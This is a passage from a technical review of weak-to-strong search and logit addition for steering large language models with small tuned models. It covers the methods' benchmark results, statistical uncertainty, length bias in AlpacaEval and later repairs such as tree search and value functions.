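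As of 2026, different vocabularies make addition slower and harder to implement, but no longer impossible. The search solves the problem more simply, by passing text between the models. Byte-level probabilities could also improve the search, since they handle chunks that end partway through a word. Given "Hello wor", the model OLMo2 1B assigns "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because " world" almost always appeared as a single token in its training data. ByteSampler can compute the probability that a text starts with "Hello wor", however it continues, which is needed to score such a chunk properly with the small models.

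### Strength, variety and odd words

Adding logits lets a user adjust the strength of the guidance continuously through a factor α. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers kept rising with α, while the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger guidance made the model decline to answer more often. A user can change α for each request, without any training, to choose a different balance between truthfulness and informativeness.

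Doubling the search's scores would have no effect, because the ranking would stay the same. The search's strength depends on W, K and L, which are whole numbers and also affect how much computation it needs. But both methods can combine several goals. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then used a weighted average of their log-ratios in logit addition. Varying the weight produced a smooth tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. The same average could rank chunks in a search, since changing the weight changes the order of the candidates.

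The methods also differ in how varied their output is. At a fixed strength, addition draws from a spread-out distribution no matter how many times a user runs it, while the search's output becomes less varied as the number of samples grows. With 460 samples, the search would write "love" in the example 99% of the time. Someone who wants ten different answers can get them from addition by generating ten responses, whereas the search generates W × K candidates for each answer. The responses left over from a single search often share most of their text, so they are a poor substitute.

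Adding logits is more likely to produce incoherent text, because it can raise the probability of the same kind of odd token that misleads a token-level search. Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.0001 to the token from the earlier example, which tuning made a hundred times as probable. If the other tokens have ratios near 1, addition raises the odd token's probability to about 1% with α = 1 and to 50% with α = 2. At any one position, sixteen samples from the large model would include it only 0.16% of the time. The search would probably choose it if it did appear, so the search can still fail, but sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes most such cases.

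A similar limit can make addition safer. Mitchell and colleagues tried adjusting only the tokens that make up the top 95%, 90% or 80% of the small tuned model's probability, and kept that model's own values for the rest. The effect was small and uneven. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 without the limit to 0.289 at 95%, but rose to about 0.35 at the two stricter settings, and helpfulness barely changed. The risk of odd tokens grows with α, but these results suggest it was not a serious problem at α = 1. Liu and colleagues likewise describe their proxy-tuned text as completely fluent.

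### Shaping the samples, then selecting

The two methods can be combined. Addition can shift the distribution that the large model draws its chunks from, and the search can then score the chunks and keep the best. In the film example, addition at α = 1 gives "love" a probability of 30%, so four samples include it 76% of the time and sixteen include it almost always. The search can then reject a sample that contains "hate" or one that begins well but becomes negative.

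Liu and colleagues built this combination for integrated value guidance. The log-ratio shapes each token, and a trained value function ranks the chunks. Using a different scorer for the second step helps because, if the log-ratio does both jobs, any text it wrongly favours first becomes more common among the candidates and then gets selected. They had mixed results when they used the log-ratio for both steps.

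Combining the search with logit addition requires everything that addition requires, including logits, and takes more compute than either method alone because the small models have to run at every token of every candidate. The combination also loses the search's limit on drift from the large model. The same formula now limits only drift from the shifted distribution, which addition can move a long way from the large model.

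### Which method to use

A small test is often enough to choose between the search and adding logits. It samples sixteen responses from the unguided large model for each of a few dozen typical prompts, and checks how often at least one of the sixteen has the wanted quality. If most sets contain a good response, or good parts of one, the search can select them. If almost none do, the search will mostly choose among failures, and adding logits is probably better.

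The test often favors adding logits when the large model is only pretrained and the aim is to make it follow instructions. Liu and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 70B with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the steered model's win rate was 88.0%, up from 3.7% without steering and close to the 90.4% of Meta's own 70B chat model. A large model that is already tuned for chat usually produces acceptable answers, and selecting among them is often enough.

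| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The service returns only complete replies | Best-of-N, with the log-ratio as the score |
| The service continues partial text but returns no logits | Search, with long chunks |
| Logits and a shared vocabulary are available, and the wanted words or format are rare | Logit addition |
| Logits are available but vocabularies differ, and the wanted words or format are rare | Byte-level logit addition |
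| Good responses turn up among the samples, and quality depends on whole passages | Search |
| The hardware serves one user at a time | Search |
| The server runs near full load | Logit addition, for its lower operation count |
| Users need many varied answers or an adjustable strength | Logit addition |
| Logits, a shared vocabulary, spare compute and a separate value function are all available | Both together |

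When rows conflict, access comes first because it determines which methods can run at all. The two rows about hardware are the least certain, since Mitchell and colleagues made logit addition nearly 2.5 times faster without changing its output. In their version, the small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the other two models then check them in one pass.

Whichever method is used, the comparison should include the small tuned model on its own. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter code model to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on two programming benchmarks. In three of the four cases, the small model alone scored higher than the large model it steered.

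## What the 2024 experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested the search on three tasks. For writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts, they trained their own pairs of small models from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and graded the output with a gold reward. For answering general instructions, they used two published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. The search beat unguided sampling on every task and with every large model. Its lead over best-of-N was smaller and, on general instructions, less certain.

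### Reviews and summaries

In the first two tasks, the gold reward both labelled the training data and graded the results. For reviews, it came from a published sentiment classifier. A GPT-2 model that already wrote film reviews produced two continuations of each opening, and one was marked as preferred based on their gold rewards. The choice was partly random, as human choices are, but the better continuation was more likely to be chosen when the gap in gold reward was larger.

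For summaries, Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on people's comparisons, then used it to relabel the same pairs of summaries. They report a validation accuracy of 0.928 for the review classifier and 0.736 for the summary reward model, which therefore disagrees with the human label about a quarter of the time. A high gold reward shows that a method met the objective the small models were trained on, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries.

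Each method ran on 1,000 test prompts with three random seeds. The large models were pretrained without chat training. The table below gives average gold rewards from the tests of W and K, with the search at its main setting of W, K, L = 4, 4, 5. The two tasks have different reward scales.

| Task | Large model | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 Large (774M) | 2.13 | 4.04 | 4.84 |
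| Reviews | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 |
| Reviews | Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 |
| Reviews | Llama 3 8B | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 |
| Summaries | GPT-2 Large (774M) | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| Summaries | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

On summaries, the search scored 0.53 to 1.03 higher than best-of-16. Under the rule that produced the synthetic labels, a summary is preferred over another 63% of the time if it scores 0.53 higher and 74% of the time if it scores 1.03 higher. The search also beat logit addition on the two larger GPT-2 models, the only ones that share a vocabulary with the guides.

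Zhou and colleagues also tuned each large model directly on the same preferences, and they report that the search did nearly as well as direct tuning on summaries. They describe a single tuning recipe for every model, from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. Direct tuning might have had a larger lead if the recipe had been adjusted for each model size.

The summaries are also the paper's clearest case of a weak guide improving a strong model. The tuned GPT-2 summarized worse than every unguided large model except GPT-2 Large, so its score was between −1.70 and −0.87. Yet using its log-ratio to choose among chunks raised the score of Llama 3 8B, which is about 65 times as large, from 1.14 to 2.01.

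On reviews, the tuned GPT-2 that guides the search scores 4.6 on its own under the gold reward, which is a classifier's score for positive sentiment. That is more than twice what any of the large models scores unguided, and with the search only GPT-2 Large scores higher. Someone who wanted only positive text could therefore run the tuned GPT-2 by itself. The large models may still write more coherent reviews, but the gold reward doesn't measure coherence.

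On the review task, logit addition did better than weak-to-strong search for the two GPT-2 models when Zhou and colleagues used the best of five strengths, α = 4, which is four times the usual setting. They suggest that this is because replacing a few words is enough to change a review's sentiment. They didn't test this directly, but it is consistent with their finding that short chunks work well for reviews.

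The strength setting could also explain the result, because α = 4 can push the text a long way toward positive words. Zhou and colleagues chose that value based on its results, but they ran the search with one fixed setting that they had barely tuned. A fairer comparison would match the two methods on how far their output drifts from the large model's, and then compare their rewards.

### What the gold reward can miss

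Some of the sample outputs in the paper contain unsupported details or repetition despite scoring higher on gold reward than other outputs. In one Reddit post, a woman asks for advice about her boyfriend, a stressed and busy physician. With the search, GPT-2 XL produced a summary that calls him "very talented", a description that isn't in the post. That summary scored 3.04, the highest of those printed for the post. With GPT-2 Large, the search produced a summary that states twice that the writer wants more from the relationship and feels insecure. It scored 0.49, slightly above the 0.33 for the summary from the directly tuned GPT-2 Large.

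Length is another concern because the gold reward has no correction for it. For one post, Llama 2 7B wrote a 31-word summary without guidance and a 73-word summary with the search, and the gold reward rose from 1.98 to 2.80. One example is weak evidence, and Zhou and colleagues give no average lengths. These would have been worth reporting, since the earlier beam-search experiment by Rafailov and colleagues also produced much longer summaries when it used more beams.

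### How AlpacaEval works

Zhou and colleagues tested general instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The model under test and a GPT-4 Turbo baseline both answer each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model as good as the baseline gets 50%.

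The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate was 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones, although the model was the same. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right]$$

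The θ term is the overall difference in quality between the tested model *m* and the baseline *b*. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and the tanh function makes very large differences count only slightly more than moderate ones. In the last term, γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of prompt *x*. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

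Dubois and colleagues also compared the benchmark's model rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark can order 38 models of widely varying quality, but much weaker evidence that a one- or two-point difference between two ways of sampling the same model is real.

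### Results on general instructions

The two guides were the Zephyr pair and the Tulu pair. The large models had already been through instruction tuning, unlike those in the first two tasks. All figures are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the "Samples" column gives both N for best-of-N and W × K for the search:

| Large model | Samples | Unguided | Zephyr: logit addition | Zephyr: best-of-N | Zephyr: search | Tulu: logit addition | Tulu: best-of-N | Tulu: search |
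|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 16 | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.11 | 13.65 | 10.07 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4 | 16.18 | 15.54 | 17.57 | 19.10 | 16.58 | 16.73 | 19.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.92 | n/a | 25.35 | 27.17 | n/a | 22.42 | 25.96 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.42 | n/a | 36.60 | 37.92 | n/a | 35.96 | 39.09 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 4 | 16.00 | n/a | 19.59 | 20.07 | n/a | 18.60 | 19.80 |

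The search raised the win rate by 2.9 to 4.7 points in all ten cases. The largest gain came when the Tulu pair guided Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was already the strongest of the five models, even though the tuned Tulu model scores only 9.46 by itself. The results therefore show no sign that a wide gap in ability makes the guidance useless within this range of models.

Preference tuning raised the small Tulu model's own length-controlled win rate only slightly, from 9.03 to 9.46, while the small Zephyr model's rose from 7.54 to 13.20. Yet the two pairs were about equally good as guides, with average gains of 3.5 points for Tulu and 3.7 for Zephyr. This suggests that a small model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well its pair will guide, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

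Logit addition did no better than unguided sampling in three of its four cases. But it generated one response, while the search generated four or sixteen, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. Zhou and colleagues also tried only fairly high strengths, from α = 0.67 to α = 4, so the two results with the Zephyr pair, about a point or less below the unguided model, may reflect a strength that was too high, or just noise.

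### How certain the lead over best-of-N is

Best-of-N is the important comparison because it uses the same small models and number of samples, and is much simpler to run. The search beat it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with Zephyr and 1.2 to 3.5 points with Tulu. On average, best-of-N achieved about two thirds of the search's gain with Zephyr and one third with Tulu.

Zhou and colleagues report no standard errors for these win rates. However, the benchmark's software prints them for both raw and length-controlled win rates, according to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). AlpacaEval's documentation defines the raw win rate's standard error by how much the judge's verdicts vary across prompts. If every verdict were a clear win or loss, the standard error over 805 prompts would be about 1.7 percentage points at a win rate of 37% and 1.2 at 13%.

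Published errors for the length-controlled rate vary a lot. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) apparently gives about 0.3 points for it and 1.3 to 1.6 for the raw rate. Wizwand's *Instruction Following on AlpacaEval LC 2.0*, a page that collects results from other publications, lists 0.9 to 1.65 points. The regression may be part of the reason, because it replaces the judge's verdicts with smoothed predictions, which vary less between prompts. An error calculated only from the spread of these predictions would be too small, because it would ignore the uncertainty in the regression.

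The standard error assumed for each win rate determines how many of the search's leads over best-of-4 are distinguishable from chance. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the search led by 1.3 points with Zephyr and 3.1 with Tulu. If each win rate has an independent standard error of 1.7 points, their difference has an error of 2.4, and neither lead is distinguishable from chance. Both methods answered the same prompts, so their verdicts are correlated and the error of the difference is smaller. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.7, still too large for either lead to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. If each win rate's error is instead 0.3, the error of the difference is at most about 0.4, and eight of the ten leads in the table pass that threshold.

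Repeated runs would have helped, but Zhou and colleagues ran each test once, explaining that each cost about five dollars to judge and that they couldn't afford more. Two more runs of the unguided, best-of-N and search tests would have cost about $250 in judging fees, plus the compute for generating the answers. Even without new runs, publishing the verdict on each prompt would have let anyone calculate the error of a difference directly.

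The evidence that the search beats best-of-N is stronger than the evidence for the size of its advantage. Zhou and colleagues scored the answers by length-controlled win rate, raw win rate and two reward models, UltraRM-13B and Starling-RM-34B. The search beat best-of-N on all four measures in all ten cases. These forty comparisons aren't independent, because they share prompts and the four measures grade the same answers, but chance alone is unlikely to have favoured the search every time.

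Some of those wins are tiny. The paper claims that the search significantly outperformed best-of-N on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, where it used 100-token chunks. Its leads were 0.5 and 1.2 points in length-controlled win rate, and 0.10 and 0.08 points in raw win rate. With chunks that long, the search should behave much like best-of-N, and the raw win rates suggest that it did.

### Length and the judge's taste

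Correcting for answer length removed about two fifths of the apparent improvement for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, probably because the search chose longer answers. The search increased the raw win rate by 6.3 points with Zephyr and 7.6 with Tulu, but the length-controlled win rate by only 3.5 and 4.7.

With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Zephyr, the length correction made the gain larger instead of smaller. The raw rate rose by 2.0 points and the length-controlled rate by 4.1. The headline gain for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct therefore depends on the regression's estimate of how its answers would have scored if they had been as long as the baseline's.

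The correction removes only one of the judge's biases. According to AlpacaEval's leaderboard page, GPT-4 as a judge may also favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. A related problem would arise if GPT-4 labelled the preference data used in tuning a small pair, because the search would then select text that a model closely related to the judge would favour. The win rate could then rise more than people's satisfaction with the answers. The 2024 experiments include no human ratings of the guided answers, so they can't rule this out.

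### Claims that go too far

When the Zephyr pair guided Llama-2-7b-chat, the search reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.65, only 0.45 points more than the tuned Zephyr model gets by itself. This result doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' description of the instruction results as weak models making strong ones stronger. The tuned Zephyr model's win rate of 13.20 is higher than Llama-2-7b-chat's 10.08, although the two reward models rank them the other way round, and all three models have about 7 billion parameters. By the operation counts given earlier, this search takes about 48 times the compute of plain sampling from one such model, so running Zephyr by itself would be the sensible choice.

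The paper describes the small tuned model in the Tulu pair as weaker than all the large models by significant margins. This holds for four of the five large models, where the margin is at least 6.5 points. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the margin is 0.62 points, which is less than most of the standard errors above.

The paper also claims that the search outperforms the other methods on every metric. Llama-2-70b-chat with Tulu is an exception:

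| Llama-2-70b-chat with Tulu | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | UltraRM-13B | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 16.18 | 14.98 | 1.902 | −5.641 |
| Logit addition, α = 1 | 16.58 | 16.85 | 2.370 | −5.381 |
| Best-of-4 | 16.73 | 15.99 | 2.145 | −5.515 |
| Search | 19.04 | 18.15 | 2.300 | −5.438 |

Logit addition has higher scores from both reward models, but the search has higher win rates in the GPT-4 judgements. The differences in reward are small, but the reward models were included to verify the GPT-4 judgements, and here their scores favour the other method. Logit addition achieved its scores with one response, compared with four for the search.

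In eight of the ten cases in the table, best-of-N had a higher win rate than both the unguided large model and the small tuned one. This contradicts part of another claim, that best-of-N and logit addition mostly land between the weak and the strong model while the search goes beyond both. So best-of-N can also improve a strong model with a weak guide, and the advantage of the search is the size of the improvement.

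### Beam search without a guide

Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra search improves answers without the small models' guidance. They ran ordinary beam search on the four Llama chat models, ranking partial answers by the probability the large model assigned them. They used sixteen beams for the two smaller Llama models and four for the 70-billion-parameter ones.

| Large model | Change in length-controlled win rate | Change in raw win rate | Change in UltraRM-13B score |
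|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | +0.15 | −0.23 | −0.042 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.029 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.250 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +0.49 | +2.89 | −0.155 |

The length-controlled win rates hardly changed, and the scores from both reward models fell for all four models. This supports the view that the search works because of the small pair. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the preferences implicit in the large models' probabilities don't match the judge's well. However, the control also differs from the search in that it extends answers one token at a time and doesn't subtract an untuned model's log-likelihood.

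Small differences in raw win rate may be noise. In the last row, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained 2.9 points of raw win rate from a procedure that slightly lowered its scores from both reward models, and several of the search's raw leads over best-of-N are smaller than that.

### The score as a training reward

Zhou and colleagues also tried the log-ratio score as a reward for training large models. Training loses the advantage of leaving the large model unchanged, but the trained model needs no search. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B to write positive film reviews, and computed the reward from the tuned and untuned GPT-2 models.

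PPO normally receives one reward at the end of each response, but the log-ratio lets training give the reward in parts during the response without changing the goal. With L = 5, the model receives the total reward for each group of five tokens as soon as it completes the group.

Across three seeds, more frequent instalments sped up training and raised both the log-ratio reward on the training prompts and the gold reward on held-out prompts. The researchers report that the trained models overtook the small tuned GPT-2, which scored 4.6 on gold reward. Llama 2 7B had reached only 4.05 with the search. Training can make positive text common in a large model's output, whereas a search has to find it among the samples.

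Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the results cover only reviews. Early partial rewards might help less with summaries, or even push training in the wrong direction, because five tokens are a poor guide to the finished summary.

### Models and a judge from 2024

The newest large models in these experiments are the Llama 3 models of April 2024, and the judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo. All the large models answered directly, without the long reasoning that many later models do first. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the benchmark's latest official leaderboard dates from December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026.

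There seems to be no published test of weak-to-strong search on a large model released in 2025 or 2026. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) runs it as a baseline, but on models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3.2. *LLMdoctor* (2026) tests a different way of guiding large models with a 7-billion-parameter one, and it uses the older Tulu 2 family. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) includes experiments on the newer Qwen3 models, but it guides them with a trained value model, so its results don't show how well the log-ratio would work.

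## Where the search fails and what repairs have been tried

Zhou and colleagues found an improvement with every large model they tested. In later experiments with other pairs of small models, the search made answers worse in many cases.

### Guidance that lowers quality

Ding, Wang and colleagues used chunk-level beam search as a baseline for their own method in *W2S-AlignTree*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. On reviews and summaries, they trained GPT-2 pairs much as Zhou and colleagues had in 2024, and the two sets of results largely agree. Chunk-level beam search beat best-of-16 for all eight large models on reviews and for six of the eight on summaries.

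For general instructions, they used a ready-made pair, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The table gives the average scores from a reward model trained on the same collection:

| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-N | Chunk-level beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
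| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Tulu 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.73 | 0.72 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Chunk-level beam search lowered the scores that one reward model gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7b-chat and Tulu 2 7B. It also lowered the scores that a second reward model, UltraRM-13B, gave Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B. With a smaller guiding pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and its pretrained version, the search lowered scores for seven of the eight large models on the first reward model and for four on the second.

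The best-of-N column helps locate the problem because best-of-N uses the same pair of small models but scores only complete responses. For Llama-2-7b-chat and Tulu 2 7B, best-of-N raised the score while the search lowered it. The pair could apparently rank these models' complete responses, so the damage probably came from pruning partial responses. For the pretrained Llama 3 8B, best-of-N lowered the scores from both reward models, which suggests that the pair ranked even complete responses poorly.

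Two features of the experiment may have contributed. The untuned small model had only been pretrained, so the log-ratio also reflects the effects of instruction tuning. The paper gives W, K, L = 4, 4, 5 for reviews and summaries but no settings for instructions. If the chunks were five tokens long there too, the search scored chat answers on much less text than it did with the 30-token chunks of 2024.

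A possible error in the paper makes the comparison less certain. Ding and colleagues print the final score as the tuned model's log-probability divided by the untuned model's, and state that the baselines used the same score. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing them reverses the ranking that subtracting them would give. If an answer has a log-probability of −100 under the tuned model and −120 under the untuned one, the difference is +20 and the quotient is 0.83. For a second answer with those figures swapped, the difference is −20 and the quotient is 1.2. Picking the highest quotient would return the second answer, which tuning made less likely.

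This is probably a misprint. The pseudocode in the preprint's appendix uses a difference, and best-of-16 greatly improved all eight models on reviews, which a reversed ranking would not do. But the text also swaps the labels of the tuned and untuned GPT-2 models. If the code contained both errors, they would roughly cancel on reviews and leave the instruction results reversed. Anyone relying on the comparison should check the released code first.

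The unguided scores are also not fully consistent between the two instruction experiments, although Ding and colleagues say that only the small models changed. Most match exactly, but UltraRM-13B scores the unguided Tulu 2 DPO 7B at −4.80 in one experiment and −5.80 in the other. This difference is larger than many of the differences between methods.

To test for this failure, a user can generate guided and unguided answers to the same prompts and have people or a trusted judge pick the better of each two. With 200 prompts, the guided answers' share of wins has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a share below 43% is a strong sign that guidance is making the answers worse. If best-of-N also loses to unguided sampling, the first repair to try is a different pair of small models. If only the search loses, the problem is more likely how it handles partial responses.

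### Good openings discarded early

Chunk-level beam search can't return to a partial response after dropping it. Ding and colleagues replaced the beam with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which keeps every partial response and can go back to any of them. Each round has four steps:

1. Start at the prompt and follow the most promising chunk at each fork, until reaching a partial response that has no continuations yet.
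2. Have the large model write K chunks of L tokens from there, each beginning with a different one of its likeliest tokens.
3. Compute the log-ratio score of each new partial response.
4. Pass the best new score back along the path, so that earlier partial responses carry the score of the best continuation found from them.

After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring finished response from the most promising branches. If none is finished, it returns the best partial response.

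In step 1, "most promising" means the highest value of

$$R + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N}\,(1 + wH)$$

*R* is the score passed back in step 4, and the rest is a bonus for exploring. *P* is the large model's typical probability per token for the chunk, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the fork. The bonus shrinks as *N* grows. *H* is the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The constants *c* and *w* control how much the search explores.

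Suppose the search has visited a fork nine times, and two of the chunks there have *P* = 0.4. The first has a score of 1.2 and five visits, and the second has a score of 0.9 and two visits. With *c* = 1 and no entropy term, their totals are 1.4 and 1.3, so the search continues from the first. If *w* is 0.4 and the entropy is 0.5 for the first chunk and 2 for the second, the totals become 1.44 and 1.62, and the search goes back to the second chunk. A beam search with W = 1 would have dropped that chunk permanently.

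Tree search in games usually scores a position by the average result of the continuations explored from it. Weak-to-strong search uses the maximum because the user sees only one response, so an opening with one excellent continuation and three poor ones is worth keeping. The paper is inconsistent about how scores are updated. In the main text, an opening takes the score of its best continuation, so its score falls if all its continuations score lower. In the pseudocode, a score can only rise, so if an opening scored well but its continuations did not, only the bonus can move the search to other openings.

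On reviews, tree search beat chunk-level beam search for all eight large models, by between 0.02 and 0.43 points of gold reward. On summaries, it did better for seven of the eight. Llama-2-7b-chat had the largest gain, scoring 2.14 unguided, 1.33 with beam search and 2.78 with tree search. On instructions, with the Llama pair, tree search beat beam search for six of the eight models under both reward models and never scored below unguided sampling. With the Qwen pair, it scored below unguided sampling for two models under one reward model and for one under the other.

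According to the abstract, the method raised the score of Llama 3 8B's summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. However, 1.89 is the score with beam search; the unguided model scored 1.57.

Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Method | Reviews, GPT-2 XL | Reviews, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, GPT-2 XL | Summaries, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk-level beam search | 4.35 | 4.53 | 0.48 | 1.89 |
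| Tree search passing back averages | 3.47 | 3.29 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Tree search without the entropy term | 4.39 | 4.57 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| Full tree search | 4.51 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.18 |

Using the maximum matters most, since tree search with averages did worse than beam search in three of the four columns. The entropy term added between 0.06 and 0.23, which was most of tree search's advantage over beam search on reviews but only a small part of it on Llama 3 8B's summaries.

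The paper doesn't give the number of rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from extra compute. For a 50-token review, beam search with W = K = 4 generates 800 tokens. Tree search with one-token chunks and K = 5 would generate as many in 160 rounds. The paper counts one pass of the large model per round, which is right for one-token chunks, but chunks of L tokens take L passes. The rounds also have to run one after another, so tree search would probably take longer even if it generated the same number of tokens.

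The two methods didn't get equal tuning either. For tree search, the paper reports the best result over three values of *c* on reviews, and over three values of *c* and three chunk lengths on summaries. Beam search ran with a single setting. In the 2024 ablations, changing W from 4 to 8 and K from 4 to 2 improved GPT-2 XL's summary score by 0.38, about as much as tree search gained over beam search here. The two experiments used different reward models, so the comparison is rough, but a better-tuned beam search might have closed much of the gap.

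A larger W or longer chunks are therefore worth trying before tree search. A user can check whether early pruning is the problem by having the large model finish the openings that the search kept and dropped in its first few rounds, as in the earlier test of prefix scores.

### Replacing the score

Better searching doesn't help much if the score misjudges partial text. In their September 2024 paper on integrated value guidance, Liu and colleagues kept the chunk-level search and replaced the log-ratio with a trained value function. They first obtained a reward model for complete responses. They then trained the value function *V* to predict the final reward from every prefix of each response in a dataset, by minimizing

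$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\left(V(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

If an opening leads to a reward of 2 in one training response and 0 in another, the best prediction of its reward is the average, 1. The log-ratio score gives such an opening a higher value. But the average depends on which models wrote the training responses, so a value function trained on other models' text can still be wrong about what the large model will write next.

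They tested two sets of guides on AlpacaEval 2.0. With the Tulu guides, the log-ratio came from the same Tulu pair as before, while the value function started from a strong reward model based on Llama 3. With the Ultra guides, both scorers started from Llama 2 7B and used the same preference data. The figures are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the search used W, K, L = 2, 2, 30:

| Large model | Guides | Unguided | Best-of-4, trained reward | Search, log-ratio | Search, value function | Search, value function and logit addition |
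|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Tulu | 10.04 | 12.00 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Tulu | 16.93 | 18.70 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Tulu | 19.51 | 22.10 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Tulu | 25.58 | 28.71 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Ultra | 10.04 | 12.51 | 12.36 | 13.31 | 15.92 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Ultra | 16.93 | 18.58 | 18.20 | 19.82 | 21.69 |
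| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Ultra | 19.51 | 24.04 | 22.78 | 26.78 | 26.46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Ultra | 25.58 | 29.29 | 28.76 | 31.57 | 29.99 |

The value function beat the log-ratio in all eight cases. With the Tulu guides, its lead averaged 2.8 points, but its better starting model could explain that. With the Ultra guides, both scorers had the same starting model and the lead still averaged 2.3 points, so the value function itself seems to be better at ranking chunks.

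Some of the differences are small compared with the noise. In the earlier results of Zhou and colleagues, unguided Llama-2-70b-chat scored 16.18 instead of 16.93. That 0.75-point gap equals the value function's lead over the log-ratio for that model with the Tulu guides. The consistency across eight cases is better evidence than any single row.

Best-of-4 with the trained reward scored slightly higher than the log-ratio search in seven of the eight cases, so someone who already has a good reward model can expect about the same quality from this much simpler method. However, Liu and colleagues give the number of best-of-N samples as 16 in one figure caption but as 4 in the tables and appendix, to match the search's W × K. Four is more likely, but if the number was 16, best-of-N needed four times as many samples as the search to reach similar scores.

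Logit addition improved on the value function alone for both Llama 2 models with both sets of guides, but in only one of the four cases with Mistral and Mixtral. A value function also works badly for choosing individual tokens. When Liu and colleagues used it to reweight each next token for Mistral-7B-Instruct with the Tulu guides, the UltraRM-13B score fell from 2.05 to −8.01.

Another possible replacement is a language model that grades partial responses. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model scores each one from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. Beam search guided by these scores improved with more candidates in every setting and usually beat ordinary sampling. But it did worse than ordinary sampling for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, especially with few candidates. Best-of-N selection, in which the judge grades complete responses, improved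 consistently as N grew. This suggests that partial responses are harder to grade than complete ones, even with a rubric.

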